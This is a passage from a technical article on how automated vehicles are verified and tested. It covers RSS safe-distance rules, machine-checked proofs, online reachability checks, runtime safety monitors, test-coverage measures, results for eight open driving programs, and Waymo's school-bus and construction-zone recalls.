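| None | 27.8 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 30.7 m |
| The rear car's brakes achieve only 3 m/s² | 39.2 m |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 41.9 m |
| The response takes 1 s | 42.9 m |

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined a case the original proof did not cover, in which the rear car has the better brakes. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the original formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car's stopping point lies behind the front car's. But the rear car gains 0.9 m during the response time and another 1.5 m before its better brakes bring the speeds level. If it started less than 2.4 m behind, it would hit the front car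 while both were still moving. Koopman and his co-authors added a term to the formula for this case. The original theorem was correct under its own assumptions, but it did not guarantee safety for a car with good brakes following a loaded lorry.

### Right of way and blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for an automated vehicle that never causes a crash. No rule can guarantee that a vehicle will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent its neighbours from steering into it. They note that a car could avoid all such positions only by staying in the car park. They start from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something that others give you, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

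RSS assigns blame by going back to the moment when the distance between two cars became unsafe. From then on, each car has a prescribed response, and a car that fails to carry it out is responsible for the crash. In the car-following case, the rear car must brake at b or harder after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than B. If everyone responds as prescribed, there are no collisions. The proof goes from one safe moment to the next and shows that no crash can happen in between.

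At junctions, the rules depend on priority. A vehicle on the minor road is at a safe distance as long as it could accelerate for the whole response time, then brake at b, and still stop before entering the main road. With the values above, a vehicle approaching the yield sign at 5 m/s (18 km/h) is at a safe distance until it is 8.2 m from the main road. This condition is a mathematical version of the caution phase described earlier.

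A driver with priority must still avoid a collision when possible. For example, if a car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light must brake if there is enough distance. A vehicle without priority may merge as long as the approaching car can stop in time.

This last condition rules out the merge in the running example, with the other car 70 m away at 50 km/h. When the vehicle under test reached the main road at 23 km/h, it had 21 m of empty road behind it, but the distance formula requires 34 m. The cars did not touch in that run, but if the vehicle under test had braked hard just after joining, the driver behind might not have been able to stop in time. To leave 34 m, the vehicle would have to wait unless the other car was at least 83 m, or six seconds, away.

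An automated vehicle can be blameless without being safe. If it often brakes abruptly, but never harder than B, it might be hit from behind more often than a human-driven vehicle and still be blameless every time. The rule about avoiding crashes that others cause reduces this problem, but only applies when an escape manoeuvre exists. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end traffic accidents, since human drivers will not always follow the rules. He sees more promise in using it to determine who is liable.

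### Proofs that a computer checks

The original proofs were written for human readers, who can overlook a missing case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions, such as "start braking now", with continuous motion that follows differential equations. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules.

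Their model is a loop. In each cycle, the controllers choose any accelerations that the rule permits, and the cars then move for any length of time up to ρ. Since the loop can repeat without limit, nobody can check its runs one at a time. Strauss and Mitsch instead found an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every cycle and rules out a collision. With x_r and x_f as the positions of the two cars, the main part of it is

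x_r + v_r²/(2b) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2B)

In words, if both cars braked now, the rear car at b and the front car at B, the rear car would not stop beyond the front car. They also proved that the RSS distance is minimal, meaning that if the cars start any closer together, some behaviour that the rules permit ends in a collision. They proved the same two results for cars driving towards each other, but left sideways movement for future research. A car can change its sideways direction without stopping first, so the same proof does not apply directly.

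Junctions are harder because either car may arrive first, and each may be accelerating, braking or stopped. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) studies a right turn in left-hand traffic, where the turning car crosses the path of an oncoming one. It examines from which positions and speeds the turning car can safely respond by braking as hard as possible. Braking can be dangerous because the car may stop in the other car's path.

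Their logic uses statements with four parts: a starting condition, a program, a condition that holds when the program ends, and a safety condition that holds throughout. They modelled each car separately, and software combined the models into a graph of all possible sequences of events. The software marked every state in which both cars occupy the crossing area as forbidden. It then worked backwards from the end, calculating at each step what must be true beforehand to avoid those states. The result at the beginning of the graph was the starting condition. The calculation took a couple of minutes, with some simple hints from the researchers.

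They then compared the condition with simulations of 2,916 starting states. For each state they tried eight constant accelerations of the oncoming car, from hard braking to speeding up, for a total of 23,328 runs.

| | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| No collision in any of eight runs | 2,296 | 62 |
| Collision in at least one run | 0 | 558 |

No collision occurred where the condition held. This confirms that the program works as intended, but it is weak evidence about safety at real junctions, because the simulated oncoming car behaved as the proof assumes. It braked at 5 m/s² once it had seen the turning car in the crossing area for 0.3 s, a very quick reaction for a human driver. The 62 rejected states suggest that the condition is not overly cautious. Some of them may be dangerous, since an oncoming car that changed its acceleration partway might have collided with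 the turning car, even though none did at the eight constant accelerations tested.

In some dangerous states, only a few of the eight behaviours led to a collision, so a random test could easily miss the danger. The proof covers these states by using the oncoming car's highest and lowest possible speeds.

### When a premise fails

Suppose a vehicle follows at exactly 27.8 m, as the formula permits, but worn brakes slow it at only 3 m/s² instead of 4. In the worst case that the rule allows for, it hits the stationary car ahead at about 30 km/h. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why brakes can be weaker than expected, including overheating, water from a puddle and low tyre tread. Slopes also affect braking, and a car in a tight bend can't brake fully because its tyres are using part of their grip to turn. A developer could assume the worst of all these at once, but a vehicle that always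 kept the distance needed on an icy hill would be useless on a dry, flat road.

One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into small regions, such as "dry and flat" and "wet and downhill", each with its own limits and its own proof. The vehicle then has to recognise which region it is in. The remaining uncertainty is how often it picks the wrong region, which developers can study statistically. Conditions that change during a manoeuvre remain especially difficult, for example when the car ahead brakes on dry road while the car behind is still on ice.

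The assumption about other drivers' braking can fail in a similar way. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the vehicle following 27.8 m behind hits it at about 17 km/h. Most cars are not built to brake harder than about 10 m/s², according to Koopman and his co-authors, but owners can fit better tyres and brakes.

Perception errors are more serious because they can make the safety check meaningless. Suppose the approaching car at the yield sign is travelling at 60 km/h and the sensors report 50. The vehicle calculates that it needs a gap of 34 m when it needs 47 m. If perception misses the car altogether, the vehicle detects no unsafe distance and pulls out. Better sensors reduce the probability of such errors, but a long enough run of bad measurements always remains possible. A proof that takes positions and speeds as given can't bound this probability, so the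 bound has to come from tests of the perception system.

The software can also differ from the model that engineers verified. Strauss and Mitsch show a controller that causes a collision by accelerating for one time step longer than the rule permits. To prevent such errors, they prove that a specific controller only makes choices that the verified model allows, and then translate it automatically into Python. The proof of the translation ignores the computer's small rounding errors.

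A program can also implement the wrong rule correctly. Haydon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the CARLA simulator's autopilot drove dangerously at a junction, even though an RSS software library was supervising it. They explain that the library essentially applied the car-following rule there, which does not address crossing traffic.

### How much to assume about other drivers

A developer can make a proof apply to more situations by assuming less about other people. But if a vehicle waiting at the yield sign has to allow for an approaching car accelerating to any speed, it will never find a large enough gap to merge. Assuming that the other car never exceeds 60 km/h isn't enough if the merging vehicle keeps to a limit of 50 km/h. By holding 60 km/h, the other car could still catch up from any starting distance, so the proof also has to assume that drivers eventually brake for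 a vehicle in front of them.

If developers instead assume that everyone obeys the rules, the vehicle can merge into reasonably small gaps, but the guarantee no longer holds when someone speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the assumed values. Developers would then know what they may rely on, but drivers could still break the rules.

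IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering body IEEE published in April 2022, specifies which assumptions a developer has to consider. IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that need limits. At a junction with a clear view, these include other road users' braking, heading and response time. According to the scenario description, other people may also violate or give up their right of way.

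The overview that IEEE's working group presented gives the limits, such as a maximum braking rate, as symbols, and someone still has to choose the numbers. This is difficult. The group's review of research on pedestrians lists speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, and a vehicle that allowed for the higher speed everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. A few values already have legal force. For instance, German rules let a developer assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives 30.7 m in the example.

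A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and validate the values. IEEE's working group on ADS behavioral safety states that the 2022 standard excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Compliance therefore supports only the premise about other road users, and only for the situations the standard lists.

### Traffic rules as formulas

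Some of the limits come from traffic law, which is written for people. Haydon and colleagues note that other researchers have translated traffic rules into temporal logic so that a program can monitor whether a vehicle complies. Signal temporal logic, introduced earlier for test requirements, can serve as an illustration. Suppose the law says that a driver joining a main road must not impede traffic on it. One possible translation is

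G ( enter ⇒ G[0,5] ( braking ≤ 2 ) )

In words, whenever the vehicle enters the main road, the approaching car does not have to brake harder than 2 m/s² during the next five seconds.

This is precise enough for a computer to check, but it isn't quite the same rule. The formula counts a violation by the merging vehicle if the approaching driver brakes at 3 m/s² because of a dog, but none if the driver swerves instead of braking. An engineer could add conditions for dogs and swerving, but each would need a definition and usually a number. In log replay, a vehicle could satisfy the formula simply because the approaching car can't brake for it.

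Words such as "reasonable" are even harder to translate into a formula. The duty of care in tort law requires drivers to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the meaning of "reasonable" depends on social norms, which change over time and become clearer as courts decide cases. A judge rules after the event and can consider the weather, the sightlines and what the driver could have known. A formula has thresholds that are fixed in advance. This makes the vehicle's duties predictable and checkable, but it also means that braking at 1.9 m/s² is acceptable and braking at 2.1 m/s² is a violation in all circumstances. A proof that the vehicle satisfies the formula does not show whether a court would accept the threshold.

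The law also permits some actions without requiring them. A driver who may pull out may also wait, and a formula about what happened in a run cannot by itself record that the driver had this choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) therefore restates RSS in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission. In this version, vehicles must avoid aggressive driving and may drive assertively. Researchers can then check what the rules logically imply, including any duty that nobody intended. The line between assertive and aggressive driving still depends on what a society accepts.

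### Checking each plan while driving

The proofs so far cover types of situation that engineers analysed in advance, and real traffic rarely matches these exactly. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that even after grouping similar situations, there would be too many to verify beforehand. Their system instead checks each planned movement while the vehicle is driving.

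The main tool is reachability analysis. A program starts with another car's measured position and speed, and with limits on its acceleration, braking and route. For each short interval over the next few seconds, it calculates a region that contains every place the car could be. The region may be larger than necessary, which makes the automated vehicle more cautious, but it must never be too small. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, treat a plan as safe if the space the automated vehicle occupies never overlaps the regions other road users could occupy. Their method also allows for sensor noise and disturbances, and they demonstrated it in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

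In the running example, the approaching car is 70 m from the merge point and travelling at 50 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 12 m, which is 58 m before the merge point. If it keeps to a limit of 50 km/h, it can travel at most 69.4 m in five seconds, which leaves it just short of the merge point. After five seconds, its front must therefore be between these two positions. By then the rear of the vehicle under test, which pulled out at 2 m/s², is 10 m beyond the merge point, so the two vehicles do not overlap at that moment.

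Now suppose the program assumes that the approaching car could accelerate at 3 m/s² up to 60 km/h. The front of that car could then be 12 m beyond the merge point, overlapping the merging vehicle by 2 m, so the program rejects the plan and the vehicle waits. The two calculations differ only in the assumed speed limit.

Rejecting a plan is safe only if the vehicle has a safe alternative. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* describes a safety layer that checks the planner's intended movement and supplies a fallback for critical situations. Its standard is "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules. At a junction, a vehicle that has not yet entered the main road can stop at the sign. Once it has entered, stopping may be the most dangerous option, so it needs a verified way to continue before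 it enters.

The vehicle repeats this scheme in every planning cycle. It carries out a new plan only if the program has verified both the next part of the movement and a fallback that starts where that part ends. If the check fails or takes too long, the vehicle uses the fallback from the previous cycle. It therefore always has a verified option, provided it started with one and the assumptions continue to hold.

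Computing time is a practical constraint. A planner that updates its plan 20 times a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each check. Pek wrote that earlier online methods were too slow for this rate, and that many had no way to find an alternative when a plan was unsafe. Checks also take longer when more road users are nearby, as at a busy junction. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff first compute a coarse result that overestimates where others could go, then refine it if time remains. If time runs out, the vehicle may pass up a gap it could have used, but it doesn't accept an unsafe plan.

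### Guarding a planner that nobody has verified

None of these methods proves that a complete driving system is safe, and Li and colleagues consider such a proof virtually impossible. A proof needs a precise requirement, but nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a cyclist. It also needs a model of the component simple enough to reason about, but a large neural network has no readable rules that an engineer could check.

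The prospects are better for individual components, because researchers have methods for checking some properties of neural networks. Luckcuck gives the example of checking whether two images that look identical to a person could receive different classifications. A network that passes this check can still give both images the same wrong classification, but passing does rule out one kind of error. Luckcuck recommends using learned components only where they are needed and designing the rest of the system so that their failures can't spread.

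For planners, this leads to a design called the simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) combines it with RSS. A complex planner, which may be a neural network, drives most of the time. A small monitor checks the RSS condition and hands control to a simple, verified response when the condition fails. The planner takes over again once the condition holds with some margin. The proof covers the monitor and the response but treats the planner as a black box, so developers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof.

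Such a monitor could have caught the faulty five-second rule from the previous section. Under that rule, the vehicle pulled out in front of a car that was 77 m away and travelling at 55 km/h. When the vehicle reached the main road, the gap behind it would have been 24 m, less than the RSS distance of 41 m. A monitor that predicted this gap would have kept the vehicle at the sign. It would also have prevented the merge in front of the car 70 m away at 50 km/h, even though that merge ended without contact.

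The monitor depends on accurate inputs. If it uses the same object list as the planner and a car is missing from that list, neither can account for the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore call for at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect any object, but this works only if the systems don't tend to fail in the same conditions.

The monitor also needs a suitable response for each situation. Hard braking is usually the right response when following another car, but it may leave a vehicle stranded across a junction. Haydon and colleagues suggest building a catalogue of responses, including accelerating to clear the junction, each with its own starting condition. The vehicle could then choose any response whose condition is met. Verified responses can also be harsh, so a planner that triggers them often will make the ride uncomfortable and may surprise the drivers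 behind.

Simulation can expose mistakes in the proof's model as well as in the planner. Strauss and Mitsch derive their monitors automatically from the verified model, so an alarm means a car has done something the model does not allow. If a simulated crash follows an alarm, engineers should look for a broken assumption or a fault in the controller. The model is wrong if there was no alarm before the crash, and engineers can use the recorded sequence of actions to start looking for the error.

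## Coverage: what passed tests say about untested situations

A developer can run only some of the possible tests. Coverage measures how much of the space of relevant situations a set of tests has explored. A passed test is direct evidence about one situation, so any broader conclusion requires a reason to think the vehicle would also pass in untested situations.

### Coverage in ordinary software

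In software engineering, coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that ran in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred, so full coverage requires the condition in every "if" to be true at least once and false at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter and, for decisions that combine several conditions, requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own.

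Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. Under the faulty five-second rule from the section on scenarios, the vehicle pulls out if the approaching car is at least five seconds away and otherwise waits. Two tests with the car approaching at 50 km/h, one from 100 m away and one from 40 m, run every instruction and both branches. The vehicle passes both tests, but neither reveals the fault that occurs when the car is 77 m away and travelling at 55 km/h. Measuring coverage still shows an engineer which parts of the program no test has run.

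Joseph Sifakis, who co-wrote both papers by Li and colleagues, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that driving software built on neural networks has no useful internal measure of test coverage. A tester can record which artificial neurons were active during a run, but nobody knows how that activity relates to the situations that matter for safety. Testers therefore have to measure coverage of traffic situations instead. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed that, under any such measure, two sets of tests with the same coverage should produce roughly the same results.

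### Layouts, values, combinations and conditions

A test programme can cover road layouts, parameter values, combinations of values, and the conditions in the ODD. High coverage of one gives no information about coverage of the others.

Random routes give poor coverage of road layouts such as roundabouts, motorway slip roads, and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. The simulator Carla has only two roundabouts across its ten built-in maps, as Li and colleagues pointed out in 2025, so a vehicle on random routes would rarely meet one.

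Within a layout, a tester can divide the range of each quantity into steps and count how many the tests cover. The result depends on the step size. If a vehicle fails only when the approaching car is between 85 and 95 m away, tests at 80 m and 120 m will miss the failure.

There are too many combinations of conditions to test them all, as the yield-sign example showed. With ten conditions of four possible values each, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, give some evidence that combinations matter. They trained classifiers on 6,122 simulated lane-keeping tests to predict whether the car would drift out of its lane. The predictions were better with data on both the road's shape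 and the car's behaviour than with either alone. The roads had no junctions. Data on the car's behaviour also exist only once a test is running, so the combined data are less useful for choosing new tests.

ODD coverage is the share of the intended operating conditions that the tests include. For a city robotaxi, these conditions might include rain, darkness, roadworks, stopped school buses and police officers directing traffic. The score depends on which conditions were listed, so a programme can reach 100% and still omit a condition that nobody thought of.

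### Why simulated miles measure none of these

Companies often report how many miles their software has driven in simulation. Sifakis accepts that mileage indicates exposure but considers it weak evidence of safety on its own, because it doesn't show which situations the vehicle met. A vehicle can follow another car along a simulated motorway for a million miles and use the same simple policy throughout. The 183,557 yield-sign scenarios counted earlier would total only about 23,000 miles if the vehicle travelled 200 m in each. Two programmes with the same mileage can therefore give very different results, so mileage doesn't meet the condition that Li and colleagues set for a coverage measure.

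Counting tests or crashes has a similar weakness. DoppelTest, an automated tool, generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. According to Li and colleagues, only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with differences that should not have mattered to the vehicle under test, such as extra objects elsewhere.

### The hardest merge that should succeed

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed a way to choose tests that would cover many situations at once. The method calculates the most difficult test a vehicle should be able to pass, then tests around that point. It describes the vehicle's abilities with three functions. The last column gives the functions' values for a vehicle that starts from rest 10 m before the merge point, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², on a main road with a limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h).

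| Function | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B(v) | distance needed to stop from speed v | B(15) = 22.5 m |
| AT(v, x) | time needed to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v | AT(0, 10) = 3.16 s |
| AV(v, x) | speed reached after accelerating from speed v over distance x | AV(0, 10) = 6.3 m/s |

With v_l as the speed limit on the main road, the vehicle may go if two conditions hold:

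x_a ≥ B(v_l) + v_l · AT(v_e, x_e)

x_f ≥ B(AV(v_e, x_e))

The first condition assumes that the approaching car is travelling at the speed limit of 15 m/s. In the 3.16 s that the vehicle under test takes to cover its 10 m, the approaching car travels 15 × 3.16 = 47.4 m. It then needs another 22.5 m to stop before the merge point, so it must start at least 69.9 m away. The second condition assumes that the next vehicle ahead is stationary. The vehicle under test reaches the merge point at 6.3 m/s and needs 4 m to stop, so x_f must be at least 4 m. Until both conditions hold, the vehicle under test stays in the caution phase, where its braking distance must not exceed its distance to the merge point (B(v_e) ≤ x_e). At 10 m from the merge point, this allows speeds up to 10 m/s.

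The formula has no term for the other driver's response time, which is one reason it is more permissive than the RSS rule. Allowing one second would add 15 m. If the main-road car travels at 50 km/h, as in the running example, the limit is 63 m, so the formula allows the merge from 70 m, although RSS rules it out.

A yield sign suits the method because the approaching car has priority and doesn't have to react to the vehicle under test. The tester can therefore fix the approaching car's movement in advance without making the test unfair.

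### How one pass could stand for thousands

Any merging manoeuvre that is safe when the approaching car starts 70 m away is also safe when it starts 80 m away, because the car is then further back at every moment. The manoeuvre is also safe in easier cases where the car is slower or there is more free space beyond the junction.

A vehicle that passes the harder test should therefore pass all the easier ones. Li and colleagues call this property rationality. The earlier logical scenario had the approaching car at 30 to 150 m and 30 to 70 km/h, with 20 to 200 m of free space. If a vehicle has this property, a single pass with the car at 70 m and 54 km/h and 20 m of free space would cover every case with a car at least as far away, no faster, and with at least as much space, which is 81 × 25 × 37 = 74,925 of the 183,557 concrete scenarios.

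A second property, determinacy, would extend the result to the states that occur during the test. About 1.6 seconds into the merge, for example, the vehicle is 7.5 m from the merge point and moving at 3.2 m/s, and the other car is 46 m away. If the vehicle is determinate, a new test that starts from this state will end the same way as the original, so there is no need to run it.

The tester still has to deal with different starting speeds. A vehicle 10 m from the merge point can merge safely from rest if the other car is at least 69.9 m away, or at least 45.5 m away if the vehicle starts at 5 m/s. If it passes both of these tests, the tester can also accept every starting speed in between, but only for distances of 69.9 m or more. A vehicle starting at 3 m/s could merge safely with the other car 52.5 m away, so the two tests cover 82% of its safe distances up to 150 m. In their 2025 paper,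 Li and colleagues define coverage as a ratio of this kind, and the tester can raise it by testing more starting speeds.

This coverage measure has a clear meaning, but it assumes that the driving program will choose a safe manoeuvre, which is always available in the easier case.

### Where the inference fails

Apollo, an open-source driving platform, did not always choose it. Li and colleagues tested version 8.0 in 2024 on a merge with a speed limit of 80 km/h. In the tests from standstill, the vehicle started at the merge point itself, so the critical distance was just the other car's stopping distance, 59.5 m. With the other car up to 85 m away, Apollo waited, which was cautious but safe. With the car 95 m away or more, it merged safely whenever there was any free space beyond the junction. At 90 m, the result depended on how much space there was:

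| Free space beyond the junction | Result with the other car 90 m away |
|---|---|
| 0 m | waited |
| 5–30 m | merged safely |
| 35–85 m | waited |
| 90–320 m | drove into the side of the other car |

In the runs that ended in a collision, the vehicle hesitated and then pulled out just as the other car reached the merge point, even though more free space should have made the merge easier. In a test at the calculated limit of 59.5 m, the vehicle would have waited safely. Random testing would probably have needed many attempts, because choosing both distances at random from 0 to 320 m lands in this region only about 2% of the time. The researchers found it because they started with steps of 40 m and then refined the interval in which Apollo switched from waiting to going.

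When the vehicle under test approached at 15 m/s, it went first in most tests if the other car was 65 to 80 m away, but waited if that car was 90 to 150 m away. The argument for rationality assumes that the other car's movement stays the same, but an autopilot was driving that car too, and it reacted. It stopped and let the vehicle under test go when it was closer, but had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass first when it was further away. Some of the apparent irrationality may therefore come from the other car.

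### Eight open driving programs

In 2025, Li and colleagues reported tests of eight open driving programs. Four are modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL), and four are end-to-end systems built on neural networks (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). They tested each one on merges, lane changes, and junctions with yield signs and traffic lights. They varied the distances to the approaching car and the vehicle ahead, and looked for cases in which a program passed a test but failed an easier one, or waited unnecessarily. The table shows the share of merging tests with each kind of failure.

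| Program | Unsafe near the switch from waiting to going | Unsafe after passing a harder test | Needless waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | – | 12.7% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | – | – |
| Carla | 9.0% | – | – |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | – | – |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 1.7% | – |
| MILE | 9.5% | – | – |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | 4.2% | – |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | 4.9% | – |

Across the four manoeuvres, five of the eight programs (Apollo and the four end-to-end systems) violated rationality. MILE's violations occurred at traffic lights. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 m away, but when the researchers added a second car behind the first, it waited for both, although the second car should have made no difference. In earlier tests, some programs passed a scenario and then failed it after the tester rotated the whole scene on the map.

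The percentages depend on how many tests the researchers placed near the difficult boundary, so they are not failure rates for the road. Classifying the failures also involves some judgement. Apollo's 0.8% appears to consist of the eight collisions at 90 m, which the paper counts as failures near the switch. But they also fit its definition of irrational failures, because Apollo had merged safely with less free space.

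A rational program can still be unsafe. LGSVL was consistent, but it had the most unsafe merges and failed the traffic-light tests from all four starting speeds. Consistency makes testing easier because testers can find such failures near the calculated limit without searching everywhere else.

Even fewer programs were determinate. All eight violated determinacy when accelerating, and all but LGSVL violated it when braking. In the 2024 tests, Apollo needed 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and had slowed to 15 m/s with 20.4 m left. But when a test started at 15 m/s, it needed 31.7 m to stop. A tester who assumed that the first run covered the second would have missed a crash. The Carla program crossed a junction safely in one run. When it was restarted from 2.7 m into that run, with the other car where it had been at that moment, it accelerated more gently and collided.

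This result depends partly on how a state is defined. Apollo increases its braking gradually, so a car that is already braking hard stops sooner than one that has just begun. Real brakes also take time to build up force. Adding current acceleration to the position and speed that define a state might remove some of the discrepancy, but testers would have another quantity to cover.

To repeat a test exactly, the researchers had to set fixed values for random settings in Carla and LGSVL, change how Autoware schedules its modules, and switch off an option in Apollo that lets modules run in parallel. In its normal configuration, a program could behave differently on two identical runs, so passing a test once would not establish that it would pass the same test again.

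### False acceptance and false rejection

Coverage is also of little use if the individual verdicts are wrong. A false acceptance occurs when a vehicle passes a test without having shown that it can handle the situation. The vehicle from the opening section that drives through the merge without looking is an extreme example. A false acceptance can also occur when a vehicle approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it continue unchanged, because the tester can't tell whether it saw the light.

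Li and colleagues call a test irrelevant if the vehicle can pass it without changing its speed. In the worked example, a vehicle 10 m from the merge point at 5 m/s can hold its speed if the other car is at least 52.5 m away. Between 45.5 and 52.5 m, it has to accelerate to go first, and below 45.5 m it has to give way. Only tests below 52.5 m distinguish a vehicle that responds to traffic from one that ignores it, but if distances were chosen at random between 30 and 150 m, more than 80% of the tests would be irrelevant.

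A false rejection occurs when a vehicle fails a test that it could not have passed, a problem already familiar from adversarial search. Li and colleagues collected figures from earlier analyses that looked at who caused the simulated accidents:

| Test method | Accidents examined | Not the fault of the vehicle under test |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
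| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |
| Carla Leaderboard | 104 | 25 |

The calculated limit is meant to prevent both errors, but the tester has to calculate it correctly. The 2025 paper leaves the other car's stopping distance out of the merge condition, which lowers the limit in the example from 70 m to 47 m. If the other car is 47 m away, both cars would reach the merge point at the same moment, with the other car travelling more than twice as fast. A tester using the 47 m limit could therefore wrongly judge a vehicle overcautious for waiting for a car 50 m away.

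### Can anyone declare a robotaxi safe?

In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Xiao, 2026), Sifakis said that without a coverage standard there is no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe. Asked about an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, he called it technically meaningless. He said the company would have to relate those miles to real driving and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

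He considers a proof for a complete driving system out of reach, so the evidence has to come from tests. A finite set of tests supports a general claim only if a coverage theory connects the tested situations to the untested ones. The usual connection is rationality, which fails for most of the systems he and his colleagues examined.

Sifakis suggests dividing the problem into parts. He estimates that driving involves about 15 different manoeuvres, which engineers can verify one at a time. They then have to verify the combinations, which is harder. He has a professional interest in this approach. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. The company is applying a similar method to passenger pick-up and drop-off.

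A developer of commercial robotaxis can reasonably object that the failure percentages in Li and colleagues' tests don't predict how its vehicles will drive. The tests covered only open software, some of it written for research or to drive background traffic in a simulator, and commercial systems have different software and far more engineering behind them. The objection is weaker against Sifakis's argument about evidence. A company that wants to infer performance in easy cases from performance in hard ones has to show that its own system is rational, even if the system is commercial. It could run the same kind of tests and publish the results.

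Road records are a better reply. Vehicles in real traffic meet situations about as often as those situations naturally arise, including ones nobody thought to list, so a good record is evidence of safety even without a theory of coverage. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, relies on this argument. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer cites 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have.

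How far this answers Sifakis depends on what "safe" means. If it means causing fewer injuries than human drivers do, a long enough record can support the claim, provided that future roads and software resemble those in the record. Sifakis's standard is much stricter, about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for critical systems, or one failure in three billion miles at an average of 30 mph. He also wants to know which situations a vehicle can handle, and an average doesn't show that. A vehicle can have a good overall record and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon situation, as Waymo's recalls illustrate.

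### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped bus. NHTSA estimated that 2,000 vehicles used the same system (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

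Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. A simulated test that ended when the vehicle stopped would have recorded a pass.

All the affected vehicles had received new software by the time of the filing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had already complained in a letter that earlier updates were "clearly not working as intended". The letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, described a vehicle passing a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining another incident on 12 January 2026, after the recall, along with similar ones involving the district's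 buses.

It is unclear from the incidents whether Waymo had simulated stopped school buses beforehand. Waymo might have tested them but missed this sequence of events, or the simulated buses might have differed from real ones in some important way. It might also have run no such tests, and only that would be a simple gap in ODD coverage. Waymo's test records would be needed to determine which explanation is correct.

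### Closed freeways

In the second failure, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, six times in total on 11 and 19 April 2026. By the time Waymo issued a recall in June, its vehicles had entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall lists 3,871 affected systems. The agency describes the defect as software that may let a vehicle enter a closed construction zone and continue driving.

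According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the vehicle might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A vehicle with the second problem could pass every test with only a closure and every test with only another hazard, and still make the wrong choice when it met both. As with the school buses, the failures alone don't show whether Waymo had simulated such closures.

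Li and colleagues' method would not have filled this gap, because they test only nominal conditions, which they define to exclude temporary construction sites. Full coverage of their four manoeuvres would therefore not show how a vehicle handles a closed ramp.

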